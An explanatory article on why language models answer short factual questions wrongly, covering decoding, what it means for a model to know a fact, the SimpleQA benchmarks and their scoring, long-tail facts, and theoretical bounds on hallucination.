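# Why language models answer short factual questions wrongly, even when they know the answer

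## How a language model answers a short factual question

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Given the start of a passage, it assigns a probability to everything that might come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT are language models with extra training that makes them answer requests. People often ask them short factual questions, such as who wrote a book or what year a bridge opened. The models often answer from memory, without a search engine or a document to read, and a question they must answer this way is called a closed-book question. A model's parametric knowledge is the factual information that training has stored in its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that make up the network.

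Language models answer many closed-book questions correctly. When they get one wrong, the false answer tends to look as fluent and confident as a true one, and it does not show whether the model never learned the fact or learned it but failed to recall it.

### Tokens and the probability of an answer

Models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A common name may be one token, while a rare surname may take four or five. The network uses the text so far to compute a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax then takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials. The resulting probabilities sum to one and are called the next-token distribution.

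Most answers run to several tokens. The model produces them one at a time, and each new token joins the text that the next prediction starts from. So the probability of a whole answer a, made of tokens a_1 to a_n, to a question q is a product:

P(a | q) = ∏ P(a_i | q, a_1 … a_{i−1}), for i = 1 to n

Suppose a model is asked which city houses the Hermitage Museum. It gives "Saint" a probability of 0.5 and, after "Saint", gives "Petersburg" a probability of 0.96. "Saint Petersburg" therefore has a probability of 0.48, ignoring the token that ends the answer. "St Petersburg" names the same city but starts with a different token, so it has a separate probability, perhaps 0.3. These wordings are surface forms of one answer. The formula gives a probability for each string of tokens but no single probability for the fact.

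### From probabilities to text

Decoding means choosing a token from the distribution at each step. Greedy decoding always chooses the most probable token. Sampling chooses a token at random, weighted by probability, so the same question can get different answers on different runs.

Most systems that sample also have a setting called temperature. With u_l for the logit of token l and t for the temperature, *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) gives the formula as:

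p_l = exp(u_l / t) / Σ_k exp(u_k / t)

In a simplified example with made-up numbers, a model asked for the capital of Australia has only three tokens to choose from, with logits of 2 for "Sydney", 1 for "Canberra" and 0 for "Melbourne".

| Temperature | Sydney | Canberra | Melbourne |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

A low temperature sharpens the distribution and a high one flattens it, but neither changes the ranking of the tokens. Greedy decoding gives "Sydney" every time. Sampling at temperature 1 gives "Canberra" about one time in four, so ten samples have about a 94% chance of including it at least once. Some samplers also remove unlikely tokens before drawing. Nucleus sampling, as *Decoding Decoded* (2024) describes it, keeps only the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to more than a threshold.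 With a threshold of 0.6, that set contains only "Sydney" here, so the right answer can never appear, even if the model has stored it.

### What training does to the distribution

Training has two broad stages. In the first, pretraining, developers run the model over a very large amount of text and adjust the weights so that each token that actually came next gets a higher probability. To predict text about Dante well, a model has to put some probability on "Florence" in the right places. Facts get into the weights as a by-product of this training, without developers entering them one by one. Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) noted in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* that the training objective doesn't guarantee that a model will learn any particular fact.

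After pretraining, the model's distribution covers plausible continuations of documents, and a correct answer is only one of the plausible continuations of a question. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) wrote in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* that models at this stage, called base models, tend to repeat a user's question, make up further questions, add background, or answer unhelpfully.

Instruction tuning turns this text predictor into an assistant by training it further on requests paired with good answers, and often on human preferences between answers. To measure how much this changes a model's answers, Lin and colleagues had the chat version of Llama 2 answer 1,000 requests, always choosing its most likely token, and checked how the base version ranked each chosen token. The base model ranked it first 77.7% of the time and in its top three 92.2% of the time. The large differences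 were mostly in words of style and caution, such as "Thank", "However" and "sorry". In one answer, the word that gave the fact, "Chihuahua", was already the base model's first choice.

Those percentages may not hold for short factual answers. They come from long replies, in which most tokens carry no fact, and the base model was given the chat model's preceding words. Lin and colleagues also found the largest shifts near the start of a reply, where all of a two-token answer falls. *Nudging* (2024), which compared base and tuned versions of three models, found that the two versions disagreed more often where the base model was less certain, and a base model would probably be uncertain about a half-learned fact.

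Some evidence also comes from inside the network. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) gave models simple true and false statements ("The city of Seattle is in France"). They copied intermediate results from a true statement's run into a false one's to find where the copy pushed the verdict towards "true". For Llama 3.1 8B, the maps of these places before and after tuning correlated at 0.98 or higher on all seven datasets. Tuning did add new ways of representing the facts, since results copied from the base model into the tuned one almost always worked, while copies in the other direction often failed. The models were small and the statements very plain, but the most likely interpretation is that tuning leaves most stored facts where they were and mainly changes what the model outputs.

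### Closed-book questions and how researchers came to ask them

A short-form question has a brief, checkable answer, such as a name, date, place or number. How hard it is depends a good deal on what the model may consult. In reading comprehension, the model gets a passage that contains the answer. In open-domain question answering, the question can be about anything, and the system may search a collection of documents but isn't told which one has the answer. Roberts and colleagues compared this to an open-book exam. In closed-book question answering, the model can't consult any documents and has only its parametric knowledge. The difference matters even for text the model has already seen. *NanoKnow* (2026) tested several sizes of a small model whose training text is public, and every size became much more accurate when given an answer passage from its own training data.

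Testing language models for stored facts became popular in 2019, when Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019), turned database entries into sentences with a gap, such as "Dante was born in ___". Their best model was BERT-large, an early system that fills gaps using the words on both sides. On about 34,000 facts from Wikidata, it ranked the right word first 32.3% of the time and in its top ten around 60% of the time. Petroni and colleagues called their scores a lower bound because they had only one hand-written sentence for each type of fact, and *How to Query Language Models?* (2021) describes later work that raised BERT's scores considerably by varying the prompts. Roberts and colleagues used real questions instead of gaps. They trained T5, which writes its answers as text, to answer quiz and web-search questions with no passage attached. On the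 TriviaQA quiz test, the version with 220 million parameters scored 29.1% and the one with 11 billion scored 50.1%. The larger version scored 60.5% after extra training at filling in missing names and dates, which put it level with or ahead of most systems that looked things up. A year later, *Can Generative Pre-trained Language Models Serve as Knowledge Bases for Closed-book QA?* (2021) found that another model, BART, had two separate difficulties, remembering the details and answering the question once it had remembered them.

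### Four things "the model knows it" can mean

All of this work talks about what models "know", and the word covers at least four different things.

The loosest standard for knowing a fact is that the model gives the right answer once. Petroni and colleagues counted a fact as known if the model filled in the blank correctly, and *Knowledge Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, likewise counts a model as having mastered a piece of knowledge if it answers the corresponding question correctly. This standard is easy to test, but it counts lucky guesses as knowledge. On the Wikidata facts, a baseline that ignored the subject and always gave the most common answer for each type of fact scored 22.0%, so some of BERT's 32.3% may well have come from similar guessing. Repeated sampling makes the standard looser still, as the Canberra example shows.

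A stricter standard requires the right answer under every phrasing. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that completes "The capital of Germany is" with Berlin but "The city which is the capital of Germany is called" with Hamburg. *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) measured the effect of phrasing using 328 sentence patterns for 38 types of fact. BERT-large was right under at least one pattern for 65.7% of facts, but under all of them for only 29.5%.

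Newer models may be less sensitive to phrasing than BERT. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, compared two styles of phrasing across 13 recent models and found no significant difference in performance. But they compared overall score distributions, which can match even when rephrasing changes individual answers from right to wrong. Some philosophers would require more than consistent answers across phrasings. Fierro and colleagues discuss definitions on which a model that knows a fact must also get right what follows from it. Under these definitions, it is doubtful that a model knows Lionel Messi plays for Inter Miami if it doesn't also say he lives in Miami.

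Another way to test whether a model knows an answer is to see if it recognizes the answer when shown it. The test can be multiple choice, or it can show the model a proposed answer, ask whether it is correct, and measure the probability the model gives to the token "True", called P(True). A model can recognize an answer that it fails to produce. Calderon and colleagues found that 12 of their 13 models did worse at producing answers when a question reversed the order in which the source text had introduced two things, but none did notably worse on the reversed questions when they could choose from a list of answers. However, a model guessing at random among four options will be right a quarter of the time.

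In the last sense, a model knows an answer if its internal states separate the right answer from false ones, whatever it outputs. These states are the intermediate numbers the model computes while reading a question and a candidate answer. Researchers test for this separation with a probe, a small classifier trained on those numbers to predict whether an answer is correct. They must train it on other facts, or it may memorise the answer. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) warn that a probe that sorts single statements into true and false might only be detecting how uncertain the model is. They therefore test whether the probe ranks a question's correct answers above its incorrect ones, which is harder to do without information about the fact.

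A model can meet some of the four criteria for knowing an answer and fail others, as this made-up example shows. Asked "Who designed the Kelmar lighthouse?", a model gives the right answer, Marta Lind. Asked "The Kelmar lighthouse is the work of which architect?", it answers Erik Dahl, who built several other lighthouses on the same coast. Given both names to choose from, it picks Dahl again. Yet a probe of its internal states scores Lind above every other candidate, including Dahl. The model knows the answer if one correct reply is enough or if knowing is judged by internal states, but not if knowing requires stable answers or correct recognition.

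Gekhman and colleagues asked Gemma 2 9B, a model from Google, which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine of the same name, and the model gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761. In 1,000 samples it never produced the reference answer, "Volvo Buses", though it did produce the shorter "Volvo", which also counts as correct. P(True) was 0.98 for both "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group", so it didn't distinguish between them, but the probe ranked "Volvo Buses" first.

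The disagreement between tests matters in practice because a missing fact and a failure of recall call for different remedies. Calderon and colleagues use the question of which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club (Oasis). A model that gets this wrong may never have learned the fact, or it may have encoded the fact but failed to recall it. "Encoded" means that the model can reproduce the fact in a context like the one it was learned in. More training text or a larger model is the natural remedy for a missing fact. For an encoded fact, they point to further training that improves recall, or to letting the model generate intermediate text before it answers. An accuracy score counts both errors the same, so choosing a remedy requires first finding out whether the model has encoded the fact.

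## Scoring short factual answers

To find out why a model answers questions wrongly, a researcher first has to know which answers are wrong. Grading takes some care even when the answers are short, because the model may word an answer unexpectedly, bury it in background detail, give only a year when a full date is required, or decline to answer. The researcher then has to combine hundreds of grades into a score, and two reasonable scoring methods can rank the same two models in opposite orders.

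### Writing questions with one answer

By 2024 the best models did so well on older tests such as TriviaQA that the tests could barely distinguish between them. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a harder test from OpenAI with 4,326 questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno).

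Human annotators wrote the questions under strict rules. Each question needed a single indisputable answer. Annotators couldn't just ask where Barack and Michelle Obama met, because both "Chicago" and the name of a law firm would be right, so they had to ask which city or which company. The answer also had to stay the same over time, so a question about a television character's partner had to name the season.

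The annotators also had to make the questions hard. They looked at four answers from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and could keep a question only if at least one answer was wrong. Because of this filter, a SimpleQA score doesn't estimate how often a model errs in ordinary use. The Decoder (2024), a technology news site, corrected an article that had missed this point. The questions were also hard for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which wasn't used in the filter. It got 28.9% right, compared with 38.2% for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

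Wei and colleagues checked the answer key by having a second annotator answer each question without seeing the first annotator's answer. They kept a question only if the two answers matched and the supporting sources came from at least two websites. A third annotator then answered 1,000 of the remaining questions, and an automatic grader marked 56 of those answers wrong. Wei and colleagues read all 56 and found that 15 were right and 13 were the annotator's mistakes. The other 28 were due to faults in the test, such as a question about when Richard Nixon retired from the Naval Reserve, on which reputable sources disagreed. They therefore estimated the test's error rate at about 3%.

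### What SimpleQA Verified repaired

A year later, in *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues at Google (2025) cut the test down to 1,000 questions. Their main complaint was repetition. For example, SimpleQA had 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities, so a model with a gap in that area would lose points repeatedly. They allowed only one question per source page and removed near-duplicates, which left 2,664 questions. They dropped another 809 because the publishers of the source pages had restricted how AI companies may use their sites. Almost a third of the original answers were dates, so they then evened out the topics and answer types, which left 1,218.

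Haas and colleagues then compared the answer key with the cited pages and with the answers of models that could search the web. They corrected some entries and removed 145 questions because they were ambiguous or the sources conflicted. That is 12% of the 1,218 questions, far more than the 3% that Wei and colleagues estimated. Both figures may be right, because whenever Haas and colleagues had to choose between similar questions, they preferred one that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered wrongly. When the answer key is wrong, correct answers are marked wrong and the question looks very hard, so this preference probably concentrated the faulty questions.

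Repairing the test raised the score of Gemini 2.5 Pro, then Google's best model, by more than four points. On F1, a measure explained below, the model scored 54.0% on the 1,218 questions. Removing the faulty questions raised this to 56.5%, and accepting approximately right numbers raised it to 58.4%. Haas and colleagues finally discarded some easy questions to bring the total down to 1,000, and the score fell to 55.6%.

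Choosing questions that particular models fail can also lower those models' scores. GPT-4o scored 3.5 points lower on the new test than on the old one, and Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored about four points lower, while OpenAI's o4-mini gained almost three. Some of the drop must come from the selection, at least for GPT-4o. The selection may also explain small differences between companies' models on the new test.

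Anyone building a new test will need a way to find bad questions without checking every one by hand. Stanford HAI's *Squashing Fantastic Bugs* describes a method that uses statistics to pick out questions that unusually many models get wrong, has a language model assess them, and passes the suspicious ones to human reviewers. Across nine popular benchmarks, 84% of the questions it flagged had demonstrable flaws.

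### Grading the replies

In both versions of SimpleQA, a language model grades each reply by comparing it with the question and the reference answer. A reply is correct if it contains the full reference answer and doesn't contradict it. It is incorrect if it contradicts the reference answer, even in a hedged way. It is graded as not attempted if it neither gives the full reference answer nor contradicts it. One SimpleQA question asks which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. "Wout Weghorst" is correct, "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst" is incorrect, and a reply that advises looking it up online is graded as not attempted.

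Wei and colleagues read 300 graded replies and disagreed with only two of the grades. To find harder cases, Haas and colleagues ran the same grader ten times on each reply at a high temperature, then read the replies whose grades varied most.

One problem was that the original instructions required a number to match the reference to the last significant figure. A reply that put Edinburgh Castle's visitors in 2018 at 2,111,532 counted as incorrect because the reference was 2,111,578. Haas and colleagues added an acceptable range to the answer key for such questions. Counts up to 50 generally have to be exact, medium-sized quantities may be off by about 1%, and quantities above 10,000 by about 5%.

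Scoring is also difficult when the reference answer is more specific than the question, as with "Volvo Buses" in the earlier example, where "Volvo" is also right. The revised grader requires only as much detail as the question does. If the question is which city OpenAI is headquartered in and the reference answer is "San Francisco, California", "San Francisco" is enough. A program that only checked for matching text would reject it.

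The revised instructions also cover replies that list several candidates. Such a reply counts as an attempt only if it settles on one of them, so a model can't earn a point by listing guesses. Some of the resulting distinctions are small, and two models with the same knowledge can get different grades. For example, when the question asks for the names of Barack Obama's children, the reply "Malia" is graded incorrect, while a reply that names Malia and adds that the model isn't sure about the other child is graded not attempted.

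### From grades to a score

Let N be the number of questions, c the number of correct replies and w the number of incorrect ones. The model has then attempted c + w questions. Wei and colleagues use these measures:

accuracy = c / N

accuracy on attempted questions = c / (c + w)

F1 = 2c / (N + c + w)

F1, which Wei and colleagues call the F-score, is the harmonic mean of the other two. A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of two numbers, so a model can't get a high F1 by answering a few easy questions and declining the rest.

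Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions. Model A answers everything and gets 50 right and 50 wrong. Model B gets 45 right and 10 wrong, and declines to answer the other 45. The table also shows model B when it is instructed to guess, assuming it correctly guesses 9 of the 45 answers it had declined to give.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy | Accuracy on attempted | F1 | Right minus wrong |
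|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| B | 45 | 10 | 45 | 0.45 | 0.82 | 0.58 | 35 |
| B, told to guess | 54 | 46 | 0 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 8 |

Model A has higher accuracy (50% vs. 45%), but model B has a higher F1 score (0.58 vs. 0.50). Someone who will check every answer anyway might reasonably want A, but a user who will act on the answers without checking them would want B.

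Models can still game F1 to some extent, because one more guess raises it, on average, if the guess's chance of being right is more than half the current F1. Model B would therefore gain from any guess with a better than 29% chance. Wei and colleagues acknowledge a version of this loophole and describe a score without it, which gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −p for a wrong answer. A guess then raises the expected score only if its chance of being right is above p / (1 + p), which is 50% when p is 1 and 90% when p is 9. However, someone has to pick p, and the right value depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

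Chance also affects all of these scores. When accuracy is near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about ten percentage points with 100 questions and about three with 1,000. In a real test, model A's five-point lead in accuracy could easily be luck.

### Telling models to guess

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, uses the same 1,000 questions but adds an instruction to each one. The instruction, described in Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified*, begins "This is a guessing game, not a test" and asks for a single best guess. Epoch AI then reports plain accuracy. It adopted the instruction in August 2026 because models differed so much in how often they declined to answer. Without it, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2% of the time. With it, the average refusal rate across the models Epoch AI retested fell from 15% to under 1%.

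Scores from Google's method and Epoch AI's can't be compared, even though the questions are identical. In the example, model B has an F1 of 0.58 when it may decline and an accuracy of 0.54 when it has to guess. Calculating the second figure from the first would require knowing how often its guesses are right. The same problem arises with real models. Haas and colleagues measured almost the same F1 for Claude Opus 4 (28.3%) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (28.2%). Claude Opus 4 attempted only 35.5% of the questions and got 54.1% of those right, while Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted nearly all of them and got 28.7% of those right. Claude Opus 4 would have matched Gemini's accuracy if it had guessed right on about 13% of the questions it declined, but its F1 doesn't show whether it could have done so.

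The gap between the methods shrinks for models that almost never decline, because F1 equals accuracy when a model attempts everything. Other settings can still change a score. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes a comparison in which one model scored from 74% to 80% on a different test, GPQA Diamond, depending on the configuration. Scores are safest to compare when one evaluator produced them with the same set-up. Readers can run the tests themselves with UK Government BEIS's *SimpleQA/SimpleQA Verified*, which implements both versions.

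Forced guessing is probably the better method for diagnosis, because F1 depends on both how many facts a model can produce and how readily it answers. However, forced guessing counts some lucky guesses as correct and discards information about when the model would have declined to answer.

### Where models stood in 2026

Models answering without search improved quickly on SimpleQA Verified. Google DeepMind (2025) reported accuracy of 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 72.1% for its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. Epoch AI's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* lists scores under the guessing instruction of 74% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 47% for Claude Opus 4.6, two models released in the same month. Both score 156 on Epoch AI's index of general capability, so a model's general ability is a poor guide to how many obscure facts it can produce.

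The best score Epoch AI lists for any model is 94%, which means about 60 wrong answers. Some of those may well reflect errors in the test. In the check of the original SimpleQA, the grader wrongly rejected 15 of the third annotator's 1,000 answers, and another 28 were marked wrong because of faulty questions. Haas and colleagues have since improved both the grader and the questions, so such errors are probably rarer now. Even so, the test can't reveal much more about the strongest models.

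Newer tests subtract points for wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience*, from Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates AI models independently, has 6,000 questions in 42 subject areas. Its main score runs from −100 to 100, with 0 for a model that is wrong as often as it is right. Model A would score 0 and model B 35. When the test came out, the best model scored 4.8. Gemini 4 Carbon has since reached 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 at 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 46. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%.

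Changes between versions of a model show why the penalty for wrong answers matters. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 got 67.2% of the questions right, up from 65.4% for Claude Fable 5. But it also answered more often when it didn't have the right answer, and its wrong answers rose from about 22% of all questions to about 24%. The percentage right minus the percentage wrong is about 43 for both. Anthropic describes the same pattern in Claude Mythos 5.1, which declines to answer less often than Mythos 5, gives more correct and more incorrect answers, and has a slightly lower net score. Accuracy alone would make both new versions look like improvements in factual knowledge.

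Artificial Analysis also publishes an easily misread "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right. It measures how often a model answers when it should have declined. In an earlier edition of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, a very small model with one billion parameters had the lowest rate, at 1%, because it declined nearly everything it couldn't answer. The rate is therefore more informative alongside accuracy. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a rate of 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy. The newer model seems to be better at declining when it should.

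### Search and contamination

Web search changes what a short factual test measures, because the model can look up answers instead of recalling them. When Haas and colleagues let models use tools, scores on SimpleQA Verified became nearly perfect. A surprisingly high score is therefore a reason to check whether the model had search. LLM Stats, a site that collects scores, ranks DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp first on SimpleQA with 97.1%, but all 44 results in that ranking are self-reported and none is verified. An earlier DeepSeek model, R1, got only 32.7% of SimpleQA Verified right without tools, so search is a more likely explanation for the 97.1% than a sudden improvement in recall. Sites like this help readers find scores, but readers need the original report to check how the developer measured them.

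Contamination is harder to detect. The questions and answers of both tests are public, and a developer may train a model on them, deliberately or by accident. Epoch AI suspects that this happened with Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Instruct. A contaminated model has the answers in its weights, so its score still reflects parametric knowledge in a narrow sense, but the score no longer indicates how much the model knows about other facts. One check is to write new questions about equally obscure facts and see whether accuracy drops sharply.

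### The same score for different failures

Accuracy counts a missing fact and a failure of recall the same, and the other scores don't separate them either. A penalty for wrong answers applies equally to both, and a refusal can also come from either, because a model can decline a question whose answer it has stored. Even a perfect answer key and a perfect grader would only establish that the reply was wrong. Calderon and colleagues built a test called WikiProfile to find out which of the two failures caused a wrong answer.

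## Which facts a model is likely to lack

A researcher can make a decent guess about which facts a model lacks before running a test like WikiProfile. The most useful clue is how often a fact appears in the model's training text. Web pages mention a few people, places and works constantly and most others hardly ever. Facts that appear rarely are called long-tail facts.

### Counting mentions in the training text

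Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, measured how a model's accuracy on a question depends on the number of training documents about the answer. They ran a program over 2.1 terabytes of text to identify the people, places and things each document mentions, because they couldn't search for every possible wording of a fact. For the question of which city Dante was born in, they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of TriviaQA questions correctly when there were around ten such documents, and more than 55% when there were around 10,000.

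These counts are rough. Kandpal and colleagues read one matching document for each of 300 questions and found that only 33% contained enough information to answer the question. So if a fact has ten matching documents, only about three may give the answer. Counting pairs of names still predicted accuracy better than counting either name alone. Among facts whose two names appeared together in fewer than five documents, accuracy did not correlate with the number of documents that mentioned just the subject or just the answer. So a model may well lack an obscure fact about a very famous person.

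Models probably do worse on questions about rare facts because few training documents contain those facts, and Kandpal and colleagues found two pieces of evidence for this. Human annotators who could read the relevant background text did best on the questions with the fewest matching documents, so those questions weren't harder in themselves. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model, then retrained it from scratch after deleting all the documents that matched a sample of questions. The second model did much worse on questions that had originally had many matching documents. There was little difference on questions that had only ever had a few, because the first model was already poor at them. The deletions removed about 30% of the training text, which made the second model slightly worse overall, but the loss of the documents about those facts most likely explains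 the large drops.

Most developers don't publish their training text, so outsiders usually can't count how often a fact appears in it. They can count mentions in a public collection of text instead. Kandpal and colleagues compared five collections and found that the counts ranked facts in nearly the same order, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.97.

### Popularity as a cheaper clue

A simpler method is to look up how many people read about the subject. Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) used monthly Wikipedia page views in *When Not to Trust Language Models*. They built PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions generated from Wikidata entries, covering 16 kinds of fact such as a book's author or a film's director. The best version of GPT-3 they tested got 35% right overall but only 19% on the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects. Two much smaller models, with 6 billion and 20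 billion parameters, got 15% and 16% on those questions, so size seemed to make little difference there.

Some of those correct answers were probably guesses. A person's name often suggests their nationality, and a model that always answers "red" to questions about colour will sometimes be right. Accuracy was high on questions about which country something was in and had no clear relation to the subject's popularity, but it rose steadily with popularity on questions about directors, where guessing is much harder. A model is therefore most likely to lack a fact when the subject is obscure and the answer is hard to guess.

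In *Head-to-Tail*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023) sorted subjects into three groups, each with a third of the total popularity. On the film site IMDb, they measured popularity by votes, which put 767 titles in the top group ("head"), 4,113 in the middle ("torso") and about 7.5 million in the bottom ("tail"). They wrote 18,171 questions about films, books, academic work and general topics, and told the models to answer "unsure" when they weren't confident. The table shows the percentage of questions that two of the models got right, got wrong or declined.

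| Model and group | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, head | 40.3 | 23.3 | 36.4 |
| GPT-4, torso | 33.4 | 19.7 | 46.9 |
| GPT-4, tail | 19.0 | 15.9 | 65.1 |
| Llama 2 70B, head | 16.2 | 30.3 | 53.5 |
| Llama 2 70B, torso | 13.2 | 33.0 | 53.8 |
| Llama 2 70B, tail | 6.1 | 38.6 | 55.3 |

GPT-4 and Llama 2 both gave fewer right answers about less popular subjects. GPT-4 also gave fewer wrong answers about them, because it declined to answer more often, but Llama 2 gave more wrong ones. So a subject's popularity is a better guide to whether a model can answer correctly than to whether it will give a false answer.

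Popularity is also far from a perfect guide. Even on the most popular tenth of the head questions, GPT-4 got only 46% right, and on questions about books it did slightly better in the torso than in the head. Sun and colleagues asked it who wrote *Choke*, published in 1996. GPT-4 named Chuck Palahniuk, who wrote a better-known novel with the same title, but the right answer was Stuart Woods.

### Do larger models close the gap?

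All of these models are now several generations old. When they were new, the outlook for rare facts seemed poor. Kandpal and colleagues plotted BLOOM's accuracy on questions with fewer than 100 matching documents against the logarithm of its size, and the points fell almost exactly on a straight line. Extending the line suggested that a model would need more than 10^18 parameters to match humans. Elsewhere in the paper they give 10^15 as an example, which is a thousand times fewer, so neither figure deserves much weight.

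More recent evidence is more encouraging about making models larger, but not about other improvements. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested 93 open models, with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, on 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity. The easiest questions cover common knowledge, and many of the hardest are about computer scientists whose work has few citations. Accuracy rose by about 16 percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters. In a similar comparison of 100 models released between 2023 and 2026, newer models did no better than older ones of the same size, within the margin of error.

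Li explains this with a storage limit. According to published estimates, a language model can store about 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. If an institution could plausibly have been founded in any of 500 years, storing the right year takes about 9 bits (log₂ 500), which uses two to five parameters. The model can't derive the year from other facts by reasoning. Better training methods can make a small model much better at reasoning, but they can't reduce the number of bits needed to store an arbitrary date.

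How much extra parameters help depends on how obscure the facts are. In Li's results, a tenfold increase in parameters added about 30 points at the fourth level but only 8 at the sixth and 2 at the seventh. This may explain why the least popular questions in PopQA seemed almost impossible for models to answer. Across the sizes that Mallen and colleagues tested, larger models mostly did better on better-known facts, but questions that models in one size range can't answer can become answerable in the next. At the sixth level, DeepSeek V4 Pro, one of the largest open models, scored 16.5% without intermediate reasoning, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 67.4%. At the seventh, the best models scored between 22% and 28%, and Li warns that some of their correct answers were lucky guesses.

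There are two reasons to be careful with these numbers. Li assigned questions to levels according to which of six reference models, from small to very large, could answer them, so larger models do better on the harder levels partly because of how Li defined them. Li also counts a refusal as a wrong answer. Claude Opus's score fell from 73.5% in version 4.6 to 61.9% in version 4.8, probably because the later version declines to answer more often, not because it knows less.

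*Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) also found that larger models did much better on 1,094 long-tail questions, which can have more than one verified answer. The smallest Qwen3.5 model (2 billion parameters) gave none of the verified answers on 81% of questions, compared with 8.5% for the largest (397 billion). The three strongest models failed this way on less than 3%. But this standard is easy to meet, because any one verified answer is enough. The largest Qwen3.5 model gave a complete answer only 32% of the time.

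### Why a well-trained model should produce some falsehoods

These experiments do not show whether a better training method could eliminate the errors. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) showed that, under certain assumptions, a model that has only been pretrained will generate falsehoods (usually called hallucinations) at a predictable rate, even if its training text contains no mistakes.

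Their argument is about arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from other facts. A stranger's birthday is arbitrary, but the sum of two numbers isn't. They make these assumptions:

- Each training document contains at most one such fact, and every fact in the training text is true.
- The documents are independent draws from a source that doesn't change.
- There are far more possible false statements than true ones.
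- Given the training text, every statement that doesn't appear in it is equally likely to be true.

The model must also be calibrated. For generated text, this means that if we group all the statements that the model generates with a given probability, the original source produces them with the same probability on average.

Suppose the training text contains 10 million statements of someone's birthday. Of these, 8 million are about 100,000 famous people, whose birthdays appear 80 times each. The other 2 million are about 2 million people whose birthdays appear only once.

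The next birthday statement from the same source has about a 20% chance of being about someone whose birthday isn't in the training text. If we remove one of the 10 million statements at random, there is a 20% chance that it was about one of the 2 million people who appear only once, in which case that person's birthday is missing from the rest. A new statement is in almost the same position as the removed one, so its chance is about the same. This is the Good–Turing estimate, named after the statisticians I. J. Good and Alan Turing.

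A calibrated model should therefore also put about 20% of its probability on birthday statements that weren't in its training text. But it has no information about which of these are true, so if it picks one of 365 dates for a person who doesn't appear in that text, it will be wrong 364 times out of 365. About 0.20 × 364/365, or 19.9%, of the birthday statements it generates will therefore be false.

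In general, if m is the number of facts that appear exactly once divided by the number of training documents, the result is:

rate of falsehoods ≥ m − miscalibration − small terms

The small terms shrink as training data grows and as false statements outnumber true ones by a wider margin. Kalai and Vempala also showed that m is about the best possible bound. They described a calibrated model that memorises every fact it has seen and spreads the remaining probability evenly over everything else. This model generates falsehoods at a rate no higher than m.

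The errors are about people who never appeared in the training text. The model could memorise all 2 million once-mentioned birthdays, which are used only to estimate how many people never appeared. The 20% is a share of statements, not of people. In the example, about 95% of the people in the training text appear only once.

### Generating compared with judging

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues extended the argument to other kinds of error and to question-answering models that can reply "I don't know". Their main idea is that producing valid statements is at least as hard as judging whether statements are valid.

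Imagine a test in which half the statements are valid ones from the training source and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can take this test as a classifier. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors, with |V| and |E| their sizes. The classifier accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and otherwise rejects it. Kalai and colleagues proved that:

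err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model generates an error, and err_iiv ("iiv" stands for "Is-It-Valid") is the share of the test that the classifier gets wrong. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between how often the model generates statements above the threshold and how often the real source produces those same statements.

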